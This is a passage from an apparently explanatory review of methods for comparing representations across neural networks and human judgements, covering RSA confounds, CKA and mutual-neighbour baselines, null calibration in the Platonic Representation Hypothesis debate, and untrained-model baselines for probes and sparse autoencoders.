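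The correction works best in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether RSA could tell pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the second of eight blocks of layers, ordinary RSA identified at most 28% of the trained pairs, while the corrected version identified all of them. From the third block on, both versions identified almost none. They suggest that deeper layers may depend on the input in ways that a simple subtraction can't remove. They compared networks only with each other, and human judgements about what things are may depend on the pixels even less directly than a network's deep layers do. Subtracting pixel similarity would then barely change the score between a model and people.

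All these corrections remove only the confounds that a researcher has thought of and measured. Dujmović and colleagues warn that these corrections may not be enough for complex systems and images. It is safer to choose items for which the competing explanations predict different tables. To separate category from shape, for example, a researcher could use long animals such as snakes, round animals such as hedgehogs, long objects such as ropes and round objects such as balls. With ten items of each type, a table based only on category and a table based only on shape correlate at −0.03, so a system that uses one won't be mistaken for a system that uses the other. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* likewise urges researchers to alter images to remove the confounds. The drawback is that the items are less natural, so the results are weaker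 evidence of how a model and people compare on everyday things.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a confound. Colour is a fairly clear case, but being an animal is part of the concept of a dog. If the claim is only that a model distinguishes animals from vehicles as people do, removing the difference between those categories would remove the evidence. Researchers should remove it when testing whether the model has human-like concepts of dogs and wolves, because a model could separate animals from vehicles without having those concepts.

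### Language models and people rating the same words

Researchers can also apply RSA to similarity ratings that a model writes out. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, used 67 words for people, animals, natural things and man-made objects. Eight people had rated how related the two words were in each of the 2,211 possible pairs. Each language model rated the same pairs from 0 to 100. The GPT models rated them 24 times, each time under a different name such as "Ms. Olson", and the researchers averaged the results.

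The models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o's ratings had the highest Spearman correlation with the human average, at 0.740, or 0.758 without the invented names. GPT-4 reached 0.696, GPT-3.5 0.456 and Llama 2 0.245. The much older GloVe reached 0.643, well above GPT-3.5.

Ogg and colleagues tested these scores against a null hypothesis of no correlation, with a strict adjustment for 528 comparisons. Their methods section doesn't describe any shuffling of items. If the 2,211 pairs are treated as independent, a correlation of about 0.08 passes the adjusted test. GPT-4o's score is high enough that it would almost certainly also pass a test that shuffles items. The older BERT's score of 0.188 is less certain to pass such a test, although it passed the researchers' own.

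The researchers also calculated separate correlations for pairs from the same category and pairs from different ones, which partly checks whether broad categories explain the agreement. For GPT-4o these were 0.781 and 0.598, so its agreement with people goes well beyond separating animals from objects. GloVe scored 0.801 within categories, slightly above GPT-4o, and 0.485 between them. GPT-4o's advantage was therefore in comparisons across categories, such as a cow with a phone, which people don't all rate as equally unrelated. However, the within-category correlation combines pairs from all four categories, so it still rises if people and a model both rate any two animals as more similar than any two man-made objects.

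The researchers repeated the test with pictures of the 55 objects that also appear in THINGS, using distances from the fitted table of human odd-one-out choices. GPT-4o's ratings of THINGS photographs correlated with these distances at 0.606. Its ratings of the words alone correlated more strongly, at 0.686, even though the human choices were about pictures. When GPT-4o first described each photograph and then rated the descriptions, the correlation was 0.653.

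In the same study, a version of AlexNet, an early image classification network, correlated with the human distances at 0.407 on pictures of the objects cut out against a grey background. Its correlation was only 0.109 within categories and 0.051 between them, and neither was significant. Nearly all of the 0.407 must therefore come from pairs in the same broad category being closer than pairs in different ones, so the overall score provides almost no evidence that AlexNet orders individual objects as people do.

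### Matching items without being told which is which

RSA pairs the items in the two tables by name, so the dog in one is matched with the dog in the other. A harder test removes the names from the model's table, and an algorithm must match the items from the distances alone. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 27 image networks and all 1,854 THINGS objects. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) had applied the same method to colours, comparing people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

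The method, called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the matching that minimises

the sum of (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ over all i, j, k and l.

D is the table of human distances, D′ is the model's, and Γᵢₖ measures how strongly the algorithm matches human item i with model item k. If the algorithm matches i with k and j with l, the human distance from i to j should be close to the model's distance from k to l.

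The four-item example shows why this is harder than getting a high correlation. The squared rank differences add up to 4 for both the correct matching and the one that swaps car and truck. Matching the human dog with the model's truck and the human wolf with the model's car raises the total only to 6. Although the correlation is 0.89, we can't use the distances to distinguish car from truck, and they only slightly favour matching animals with animals.

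Takahashi and colleagues found a similar contrast in real networks. They compared supervised networks, which learn from labelled photographs, with self-supervised ones, which learn from unlabelled photographs, and also included caption-trained CLIP models. The self-supervised row below covers networks that learn to recognise altered versions of the same photograph.

| Type of network | Correlation with people (RSA) | Objects matched correctly by the better networks |
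|---|---|---|
| CLIP | about 0.5 | about 20% |
| Self-supervised, then trained on labels | about 0.45 | about 10% |
| Supervised | about 0.4 | about 10% |
| Self-supervised only | about 0.4 | no better than chance |

A random matching would match about one of the 1,854 objects correctly. The best CLIP model matched 26.2%, or nearly 490. SimCLR, a self-supervised network, matched none, although the self-supervised networks scored about the same as the supervised ones on RSA.

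A low matching rate doesn't prove that a network lacks the structure, because the algorithm can fail to find a good matching. The researchers ran it 500 times per network with different settings and starting points, and kept the result with the smallest total difference in distances. By this rule, even some CLIP and supervised networks were at chance level. When the researchers instead picked the run with the most correct matches, most of these networks reached about 10%. This second rule uses the right answers to choose the run, so its fair baseline is the best of 500 random matchings.

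The best self-supervised network matched 27 objects correctly (1.46%) under the second rule. Takahashi and colleagues describe this as chance level, but the best of 500 random matchings should average only about five. The network may therefore have captured a little fine structure, though far less than the networks trained with labels or captions.

A clustering test helps explain how the self-supervised networks could get a correlation of 0.4 without matching individual objects. The researchers clustered each network's representations and used adjusted mutual information to compare the clusters with 20 human categories, such as animals and furniture. Most self-supervised networks scored about as well as supervised ones, which suggests that much of their RSA score came from these broad categories.

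Takahashi and colleagues conclude that information from language helps a network acquire the finer human structure. The best support comes from two SimCLR networks that matched no better than chance before training on labels and reached about 10% afterwards, while their design and the photographs stayed the same. The CLIP models provide weaker evidence because they also learned from different and often much larger collections of images.

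## Why similarity scores rise with model size

Large models often score higher than small ones when researchers compare their similarity structures with another model's. Gröger and colleagues show that longer lists of activations and more layers, both of which large models have, can raise a score even when the two representations are unrelated. Higher scores therefore don't by themselves show that models represent the world more alike as they improve.

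The problem is most serious for centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most common scores for comparing networks. It hardly affects the RSA correlations, which stay near zero for unrelated representations of any size.

### Why wide representations look alike

CKA compares two tables of similarities, K and L. Each entry is the dot product of two items' representations, after subtracting the average representation of all the items. The score is

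CKA = (sum of Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ) / √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²),

which is 1 if the two tables are proportional to each other. The sums include the diagonal, which RSA leaves out. Diagonal entries are always positive, so they match to some extent in any two tables.

The diagonal matters more as a representation gets wider, meaning that each list contains more activations. With only a few dimensions, two random items often point in similar or opposite directions, so many off-diagonal entries are large. With thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so the off-diagonal entries are small compared with the diagonal. Two wide representations therefore both produce mostly diagonal tables even when they are unrelated, which raises their CKA score.

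Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average score after shuffling one model's items:

CKA baseline = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of items and P_A and P_B are the effective dimensions of the two representations. The effective dimension is 10 if the items vary equally along ten directions, and close to 1 if they vary almost entirely along one. With 1,024 items, two unrelated representations that each have an effective dimension of 50 will score about 0.05 on average. If the effective dimension is 200, they will score about 0.20.

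For random data with many more items than dimensions, the baseline is roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. It approached 0.8 in some of Gröger and colleagues' simulations with wider representations. They also compared pairs of real image networks on the same 1,024 images. The networks came from the same families and differed mainly in width. The score that chance could produce rose with the combined width of the two networks (correlation 0.88).

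Width also inflates the score when two representations are related. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations that share half their variance and have a true CKA of 0.25. If the number of items stays fixed as width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1.

The other score in this debate is mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN), the share of each item's k closest items that two representations have in common. With n items, its chance baseline is k/(n − 1). For example, with k = 10 and 1,024 items, two unrelated lists of 10 neighbours from 1,023 candidates share 10 × 10/1,023 = 0.098 items on average, which gives a score of about 0.01. The baseline doesn't depend on a model's width, because each list has exactly k neighbours however many activations the model has.

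### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models will match best, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, while models with 24 and 32 layers give 768. If the scores were independent draws from one normal distribution, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean with 144 pairs and 3.2 with 768.

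Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so searching across layers raises the highest score less than it would if the layers were independent, but the gain still grows with depth. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers, the highest CKA rose with the number of layers. The highest score also rises with the number of candidates when researchers search thousands of single features for the one that best matches a concept.

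### How null calibration works

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling items, as in the permutation test for RSA. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the score s with the items correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 to 500 times.
3. Put s and the shuffled scores in order and find the 95th percentile, τ.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

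With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and τ is the 191st from the bottom. If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.22, the calibrated score is 0.08/0.78, or about 0.10. A score of 1 stays at 1.

Researchers who report the highest score from many layer pairs need to calibrate that maximum. They apply one shuffle to all layers of a model, recompute the score for every layer pair, and record the highest. They repeat this many times and take τ from the list of highest scores. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the resemblance between layers, which affects how much searching over pairs can raise the highest score. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best isn't enough, because with 768 unrelated pairs, about 38 would exceed their own 95th percentile by chance.

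Kappa has the same form but subtracts the average chance score instead of a high percentile. If the shuffled scores in the example average 0.20, a kappa-style correction gives (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.13 instead of 0.10. Unrelated representations will score above the average about half the time, but above the 95th percentile only about 5% of the time. A small positive kappa may therefore be due to chance, while any positive calibrated score is statistically significant at the 5% level.

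The disadvantage is that the calibrated score depends on both the amount of agreement and the strength of the evidence for it. With fewer items, shuffled scores vary more, which pushes τ further above their average and lowers the calibrated score for the same real agreement. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that there is no agreement, because the test may have had too few items to detect it. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, subtracting the average removed the inflation caused by width just as well as subtracting the percentile.

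Debiased CKA avoids shuffling altogether. It sets the diagonals of both tables to zero and adjusts the sums so that the average score for shuffled items is exactly 0. Shi and colleagues show that a shuffled score typically differs from 0 by

√(2 / (n(n − 3))),

or about 0.0014 with 1,024 items. Gröger and colleagues found that debiased CKA closely matched their calibrated CKA on simulated data. However, it doesn't correct for searching through layers, and the formula works only for CKA.

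### The Platonic hypothesis and its re-test

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a single underlying reality.

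The main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model represented each image and a language model represented its caption, which gave two representations of each item. More capable language models tended to match the vision models better.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs. For each pair they took the highest score over all layer combinations. They then calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

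| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (the version described above) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that most of the apparent convergence in global structure came from width and depth, while the convergence in local neighbourhoods was real. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on which items are close to which. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one because two representations with the same global structure must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse isn't always true.

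The table is less clear-cut than their conclusion. A correlation of 0.45 still shows a trend, though a weaker one. All 204 pairs also remained significantly above chance on both CKA and mKNN, so calibration reduced the growth in global similarity but did not remove the similarity.

Gröger and colleagues also claim that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. They tested this with a version of CKA that counts only very close items as similar, and for most pairs of models they found no agreement beyond chance. But the raw scores were near 1 for all of them, probably because almost every item counted as similar only to itself, which would leave the test little to detect.

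They acknowledge that no independent standard exists for how similar two representations really are, so they report evidence for convergence and don't claim to prove it. They also acknowledge that the method assumes the items are interchangeable. If the items come in related groups, researchers have to use a restricted shuffle that keeps the groups intact.

### Are the shared neighbourhoods really local?

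Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the set, which may be too many to count as local. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that two models may share a neighbour in a small set because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of a million images, a vision model can match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption to one about the same make.

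They tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. As the set grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The chance baseline was only about 0.01 at 1,024 items, so it can't explain much of the fall. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the set as it grew, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA remained stable.

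Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Shi and colleagues agree that a larger set with a fixed k tests finer distinctions, and attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to this. On either reading, the overlap on 1,024 items is evidence only of coarse agreement, even though the measure is called "local".

You, Jang and colleagues raised a different objection in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026). Comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once, because mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, they needed a global score that ignores exact distances.

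You et al. used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, this score generally rose with capability even after calibration, and its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968. They then reduced the credit for shared neighbours and links whose lengths differed between the models. At a moderate setting, mKNN fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%, and at a stricter setting both fell to about 6%. The trend with capability also flattened. They concluded that models converge on relations between items at both scales, but much less on distances.

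The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all model pairs, but the researchers couldn't establish that this agreement grew with model size.

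### Can calibration hide a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also dispute the calibration of CKA. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, τ depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance baseline, which may not be the best-matching layers. Suppose one layer pair scores 0.30 and has a τ of 0.05 on its own, while another scores 0.25 and has a τ of 0.22. The τ for the maximum is about 0.22, so the calibrated score is about (0.30 − 0.22)/0.78 = 0.10. Calibrated on its own, the first pair would score (0.30 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.26. If larger models have some layers with very high baselines, the calibrated maximum can fall even as the best-matching layers become more alike.

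They tested this on four families of language models, using the rank correlation between CKA and model size within each family:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the chance baseline. When the researchers instead compared models at a fixed middle or final layer, the direction of the calibrated trend did not change in any of the four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

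Their own results are also fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. For BLOOMZ, normalising the activations differently reversed the trend at the middle layer for both mKNN and CKA. The LLaMA-1 trend still reversed when they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, although they had predicted it wouldn't.

The two groups also disagree about debiased CKA. Its correlation with capability dropped from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' re-test, but calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06 in Shi and colleagues' experiments. The groups measured trends differently, which may explain part of the gap. The smaller change is more plausible, because shuffled debiased scores differ from 0 by only about 0.001 with 1,024 items, so calibration should barely affect the trend unless the scores themselves are tiny.

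### Do newer models still converge?

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported, and their match with DINOv2 levelled off.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) that the correlation between language models' knowledge and their mKNN scores depends on the captions. Across 21 models, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a correlation of 0.46 with mKNN on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. The correlation was 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of images with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Scores on a mathematics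 test did not correlate significantly with mKNN.

This suggests that poor captions hid part of the trend. It doesn't answer the objection about coarse neighbourhoods, because Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024.

Their study makes the size of the scores easier to interpret. The best pairs of separately trained vision and language models had overlaps above 0.3 on good captions, higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text halves, even though those were trained together. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

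### Does convergence bring models closer to people?

None of these tests involves human judgements. Models could converge on a structure that people don't share, for example because they learn from similar data in similar ways.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, from May 2026, tests the link directly, using 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects. The researchers reduced each model's similarity table to 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, and might give high weights to animals or to red things.

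The researchers matched the 50 dimensions of each model one-to-one with those of every other model to find out which dimensions the models share. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to its matches. Unrelated lists of non-negative weights still overlap somewhat, so the researchers corrected the scores by shuffling the photographs. The corrected scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model typically reached 0.84.

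People who looked at the top photographs for each dimension found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. In about 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared a type of object or other concept, and sometimes also looked alike.

A model's dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices better when they were more universal, with a correlation of 0.76 across models. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions matched 42% of choices on average, and the less universal half matched 37%. That puts the more universal half about a quarter of the way from guessing to the human ceiling of about 67%, and the other half about a tenth of the way.

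The representations that models share are therefore more human-like than those specific to individual models, but they still miss most of the structure in human choices. This doesn't imply that larger models are more human-like, because universality had almost no correlation with a model's number of parameters (0.08) or ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). That result fits poorly with the idea that scale drives convergence, although the study covered only vision models.

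Models may also agree with people partly because of the training data. People took the photographs and often chose the labels, so models could have learned human categories from those choices. The researchers acknowledge that their models are mostly built for tasks people find useful.

### When one side is a small human dataset

Comparisons with people often use far fewer than 1,024 items, which raises the chance baselines. For the 48 items in Shani and colleagues' smallest study, the mKNN baseline with k = 10 would be 10/47 = 0.21, compared with 0.01 for 1,024 items. For CKA between representations with effective dimensions of 10 and 20, the baseline would be 0.30 with 48 items and 0.014 with 1,024.

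Chance scores also vary more with fewer items. The typical deviation of debiased CKA from 0 rises from 0.0014 with 1,024 items to 0.03 with 48. Debiasing keeps the average at 0 but doesn't make a single small study reliable, and the same applies to RSA.

The human data stay the same as models grow. Doubling only the model's effective dimension raises the CKA baseline by a factor of about 1.4, while doubling the effective dimension of both representations doubles it. The human data also usually consist of a single table, so researchers search through, for example, 32 layers instead of 768 pairs of layers.

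Human recordings can also violate the assumption that items are interchangeable. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) used EEG recordings (electrical brain activity measured from the scalp) of six people watching a television series. They fed the recordings to 14 networks designed for EEG and compared the resulting representations with those of vision and language models for the same scenes.

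Neighbouring moments resemble each other in both the recordings and the video. An ordinary shuffle destroys this continuity and makes the chance baseline too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one whole sequence in time, wrapping the end around to the beginning. In one family of EEG networks, the mKNN score with DINOv2 rose with network size, but the baseline from shifted sequences rose about as fast. Most scores were above chance, but the margin didn't grow consistently with network size.

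If a dataset has twelve photographs of each object, two models that merely recognise photographs of the same object may appear to agree about how different objects are related. To avoid this, researchers can shuffle whole objects, keeping each object's photographs together.

The EEG results also differ from the Aristotelian pattern. Networks that captured more basic features of the EEG signal were closer to language models on CKA, but mKNN showed no consistent relationship. Waehner and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that simple sensory features dominate the local neighbourhoods in EEG. The result is a reason not to assume that mKNN is always the better score for human data, but with only six people and one television series, it is too limited to show that CKA is.

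## Untrained models and random features as the baseline

Shuffling items can show that a model's representations are related to human concepts, but not that the model learned the relation. Even an untrained network with random weights turns "dog" and "truck" into different patterns of activations, so a researcher looking for a feature that is active on texts about dogs may well find one. Some critics within interpretability research therefore argue that a concept found in a trained model should count only if the same method wouldn't find it in an untrained model or among random features.

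*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis tested many parts of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

The paper repeats the exercise with a version of the language model BERT that has random weights, the numbers that training normally sets. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could partly predict this from the activations. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. Effects that clearly exceed chance but are no larger than a randomised network would produce are harder to deal with.

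### Random concepts, random weights and random labels

The idea goes back at least to 2018, when Been Kim and colleagues published TCAV, a method for measuring how much a concept such as "striped" affects a classifier's answer "zebra". TCAV finds a direction that separates the network's activations for striped images from those for random images. Some direction will separate almost any two small sets of images, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with random images in place of the striped ones. They accepted a concept only if its scores differed significantly from those of the random concepts.

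In the same year, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers and found that some kinds of map still looked plausible. A map that looks much the same when the classifier is untrained is poor evidence of what the classifier learned.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. An accurate probe may show that the network represents nouns, but the probe may also have memorised which words are nouns. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) therefore gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which they called a control task. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising words.

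In a hypothetical example, a large probe correctly predicts 97% of the real labels and 90% of the random ones, while a smaller probe scores 95% and 70%. The smaller probe is less accurate but provides better evidence about the network, because memorisation explains less of its success. A control task mainly tests the probe, since it changes the labels but keeps the trained network. To find out what training added, researchers have to keep the real labels and randomise the network.

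### Scoring a feature on a rare concept

Both comparisons need a score for how well a feature matches a concept. Raw agreement is a poor score because most concepts are rare. Suppose people find legal terminology in 200 of 10,000 texts, and a feature is active on 300 texts, including 100 of those 200.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 100 | 200 | 300 |
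| Feature inactive | 100 | 9,600 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The feature agrees with people on 9,700 texts, or 97%. A feature that is never active would agree on 98%. Kappa corrects for this. The agreement expected by chance at these answer rates is 95.1%, which gives a kappa of 0.39.

Two other common scores ignore the 9,600 texts on which nothing happens. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of texts with both the feature and the concept by the number with at least one of them:

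IoU = 100 / (300 + 200 − 100) = 0.25.

F1 divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two totals:

F1 = 2 × 100 / (300 + 200) = 0.40.

F1 and IoU always rank features in the same order, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). F1 is calculated the same way as the separate agreement for "animal" in the earlier example of 400 images. A feature that is never active scores 0 on both.

Neither score subtracts chance agreement, though this hardly matters for a rare concept. If a feature were active on 300 random texts, only six of them would contain the concept on average, giving an F1 of about 0.02. But if the concept is common, a feature that is always active will do well on both scores, just as the program that always answered "animal" got 0.89. That program's kappa was 0, so kappa is the safer choice for common concepts.

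### Testing the scores with wrong labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores by corrupting the concept labels. A good score should drop if a feature's description becomes too narrow, such as "black dogs" for a feature that is active on all dogs, or too broad, such as "animals". The missing-labels test simulates a narrow description by removing the label from a random half of the items that have it. The extra-labels test simulates a broad one by adding the label to random items until twice as many have it.

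Applied to the feature for legal terminology, the tests give these average results:

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Share of the feature's active texts that contain the concept | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Share of the concept's texts on which the feature is active | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
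| F1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Raw agreement doesn't change when half the labels disappear, because 50 of the 100 texts that lose their label go from matches to errors and the other 50 go from errors to matches.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on neurons and other single units in vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it dropped by at least 0.001 for more than 90% of the units in every test. Five scores passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which measures how well a unit's activations rank the items with the concept above the rest. Raw agreement dropped for only 24% of real units in the missing-labels test and 70% in the extra-labels test. The researchers didn't test kappa, but in the table it behaves much like F1.

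Researchers often check a unit's description by showing people the inputs that most activate the unit and asking whether the description fits. This measures only the share of active inputs that contain the concept, so someone who sees only pictures of dogs will agree that "animals" fits all of them. The share never dropped in the extra-labels test.

Sampling can cause the same problem. Pearson correlation passed when it was computed on all the inputs. But when half the sample came from the inputs on which the unit was most active, it dropped for only 60% of real units in the extra-labels test. Many tests of sparse autoencoders also heavily oversample active inputs, so they may score broad descriptions too highly.

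The researchers also used units whose function they already knew, such as the output neuron for one class in an image classifier. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88. Cosine similarity reached 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU both 0.81, and raw agreement 0.72. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. A score can pass the tests and still be high for a random feature, especially one found by searching.

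### Why the baseline has to repeat the search

A sparse autoencoder may have 73,728 features, as in one of the experiments below. A researcher who wants a feature for legal terminology will usually score all of them and report the best. As with searching over layers, the highest of many scores will be high partly by luck.

How much this matters depends on the number of texts. Suppose each of the 73,728 features is active on 300 random texts out of 10,000. The best-matching feature will typically share about 18 texts with the concept, which gives an F1 of 0.07. A feature with an F1 of 0.40 is far above that.

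With 500 texts in the same proportions, the concept appears in 10, the feature is active on 15, and both occur in 5, so F1 is still 0.40. One random feature would do this well about three times in a million, but the best of 73,728 random features would do this well about 18% of the time. The result is therefore not significant at the 5% level.

A fair baseline therefore has to include the search. Researchers randomise the features or the network, pick the best feature in exactly the same way, and record its score. After B repeats, the p-value is

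p = (1 + number of random searches that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value with B repeats is 1/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 repeats are enough to get below 0.05.

Another option is to pick the feature on one set of texts and score it on another. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate data for writing a description and evaluating it. This keeps chance matches from inflating the score, because a feature that matched the first set by accident won't match the second. However, it doesn't remove agreement that a random network produces reliably on every set of texts.

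### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap and colleagues tested how much of this reliable agreement exists, using Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, with or without the trained word representations at the input
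- a control in which fresh random noise replaced the input for every word, so that the same word never looked the same twice

For each autoencoder, another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote descriptions of 100 features. It was then given texts with some words marked and used the description to judge whether those words were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smaller Pythia models.

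All the randomised models except the control received a consistent input for each word, which was apparently enough to produce features that were easy to describe. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature's strongest activations were all on the word "papers" and another's on "trainers".

A shuffled baseline can't remove the agreement that an untrained model gets from its input alone. Suppose the concept is "texts that mention papers" and a feature of the untrained model is active on exactly those texts. Its F1 is 1, and shuffling the labels lowers it to almost 0, so a permutation test would correctly find a strong relation. But the relation comes from the word "papers" being in the text, and the network has learned nothing. If researchers use the untrained model as the baseline, the same feature in a trained model scores no higher than the baseline.

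Heap and colleagues offer a simple model of how structure in the text survives random weights. Suppose each input x combines a few features out of many, so that x = Dz, where z gives the strength of each feature and D gives their directions. Multiplying by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z.

The same few features are active with the same strengths and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder may still find them. Real networks also contain steps that this equation leaves out. In small experiments, a random network with such a step made word representations easier to rebuild from a few features, so random networks may add sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers don't know which effect explains their results.

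They also found that trained and untrained models differed clearly in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the randomised models, most features were active on one or a few words, and features with a wider spread tended to have worse descriptions. In the trained model, features became less tied to single words in later layers, and some that covered many words still had accurate descriptions. The average interpretability score hides this difference because a feature that is active on only one word is very easy to describe and so scores well.

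For this reason, Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that a model has learned interesting features. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones.

### Partly random autoencoders on a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The encoder sets how active each feature is for a given input. The decoder assigns each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the model's activations. The researchers froze the decoder at random directions in the first baseline, kept every decoder direction close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8) in the second, and froze the encoder at random values in the third.

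They compared these baselines with a fully trained autoencoder in several tests. Sparse probing picks the single feature that differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it predicts the concept, with 50% expected by chance. Causal editing replaces some feature values for one city, such as Paris, with those for another, such as Tokyo. The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

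The main results for one autoencoder design, on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, were:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

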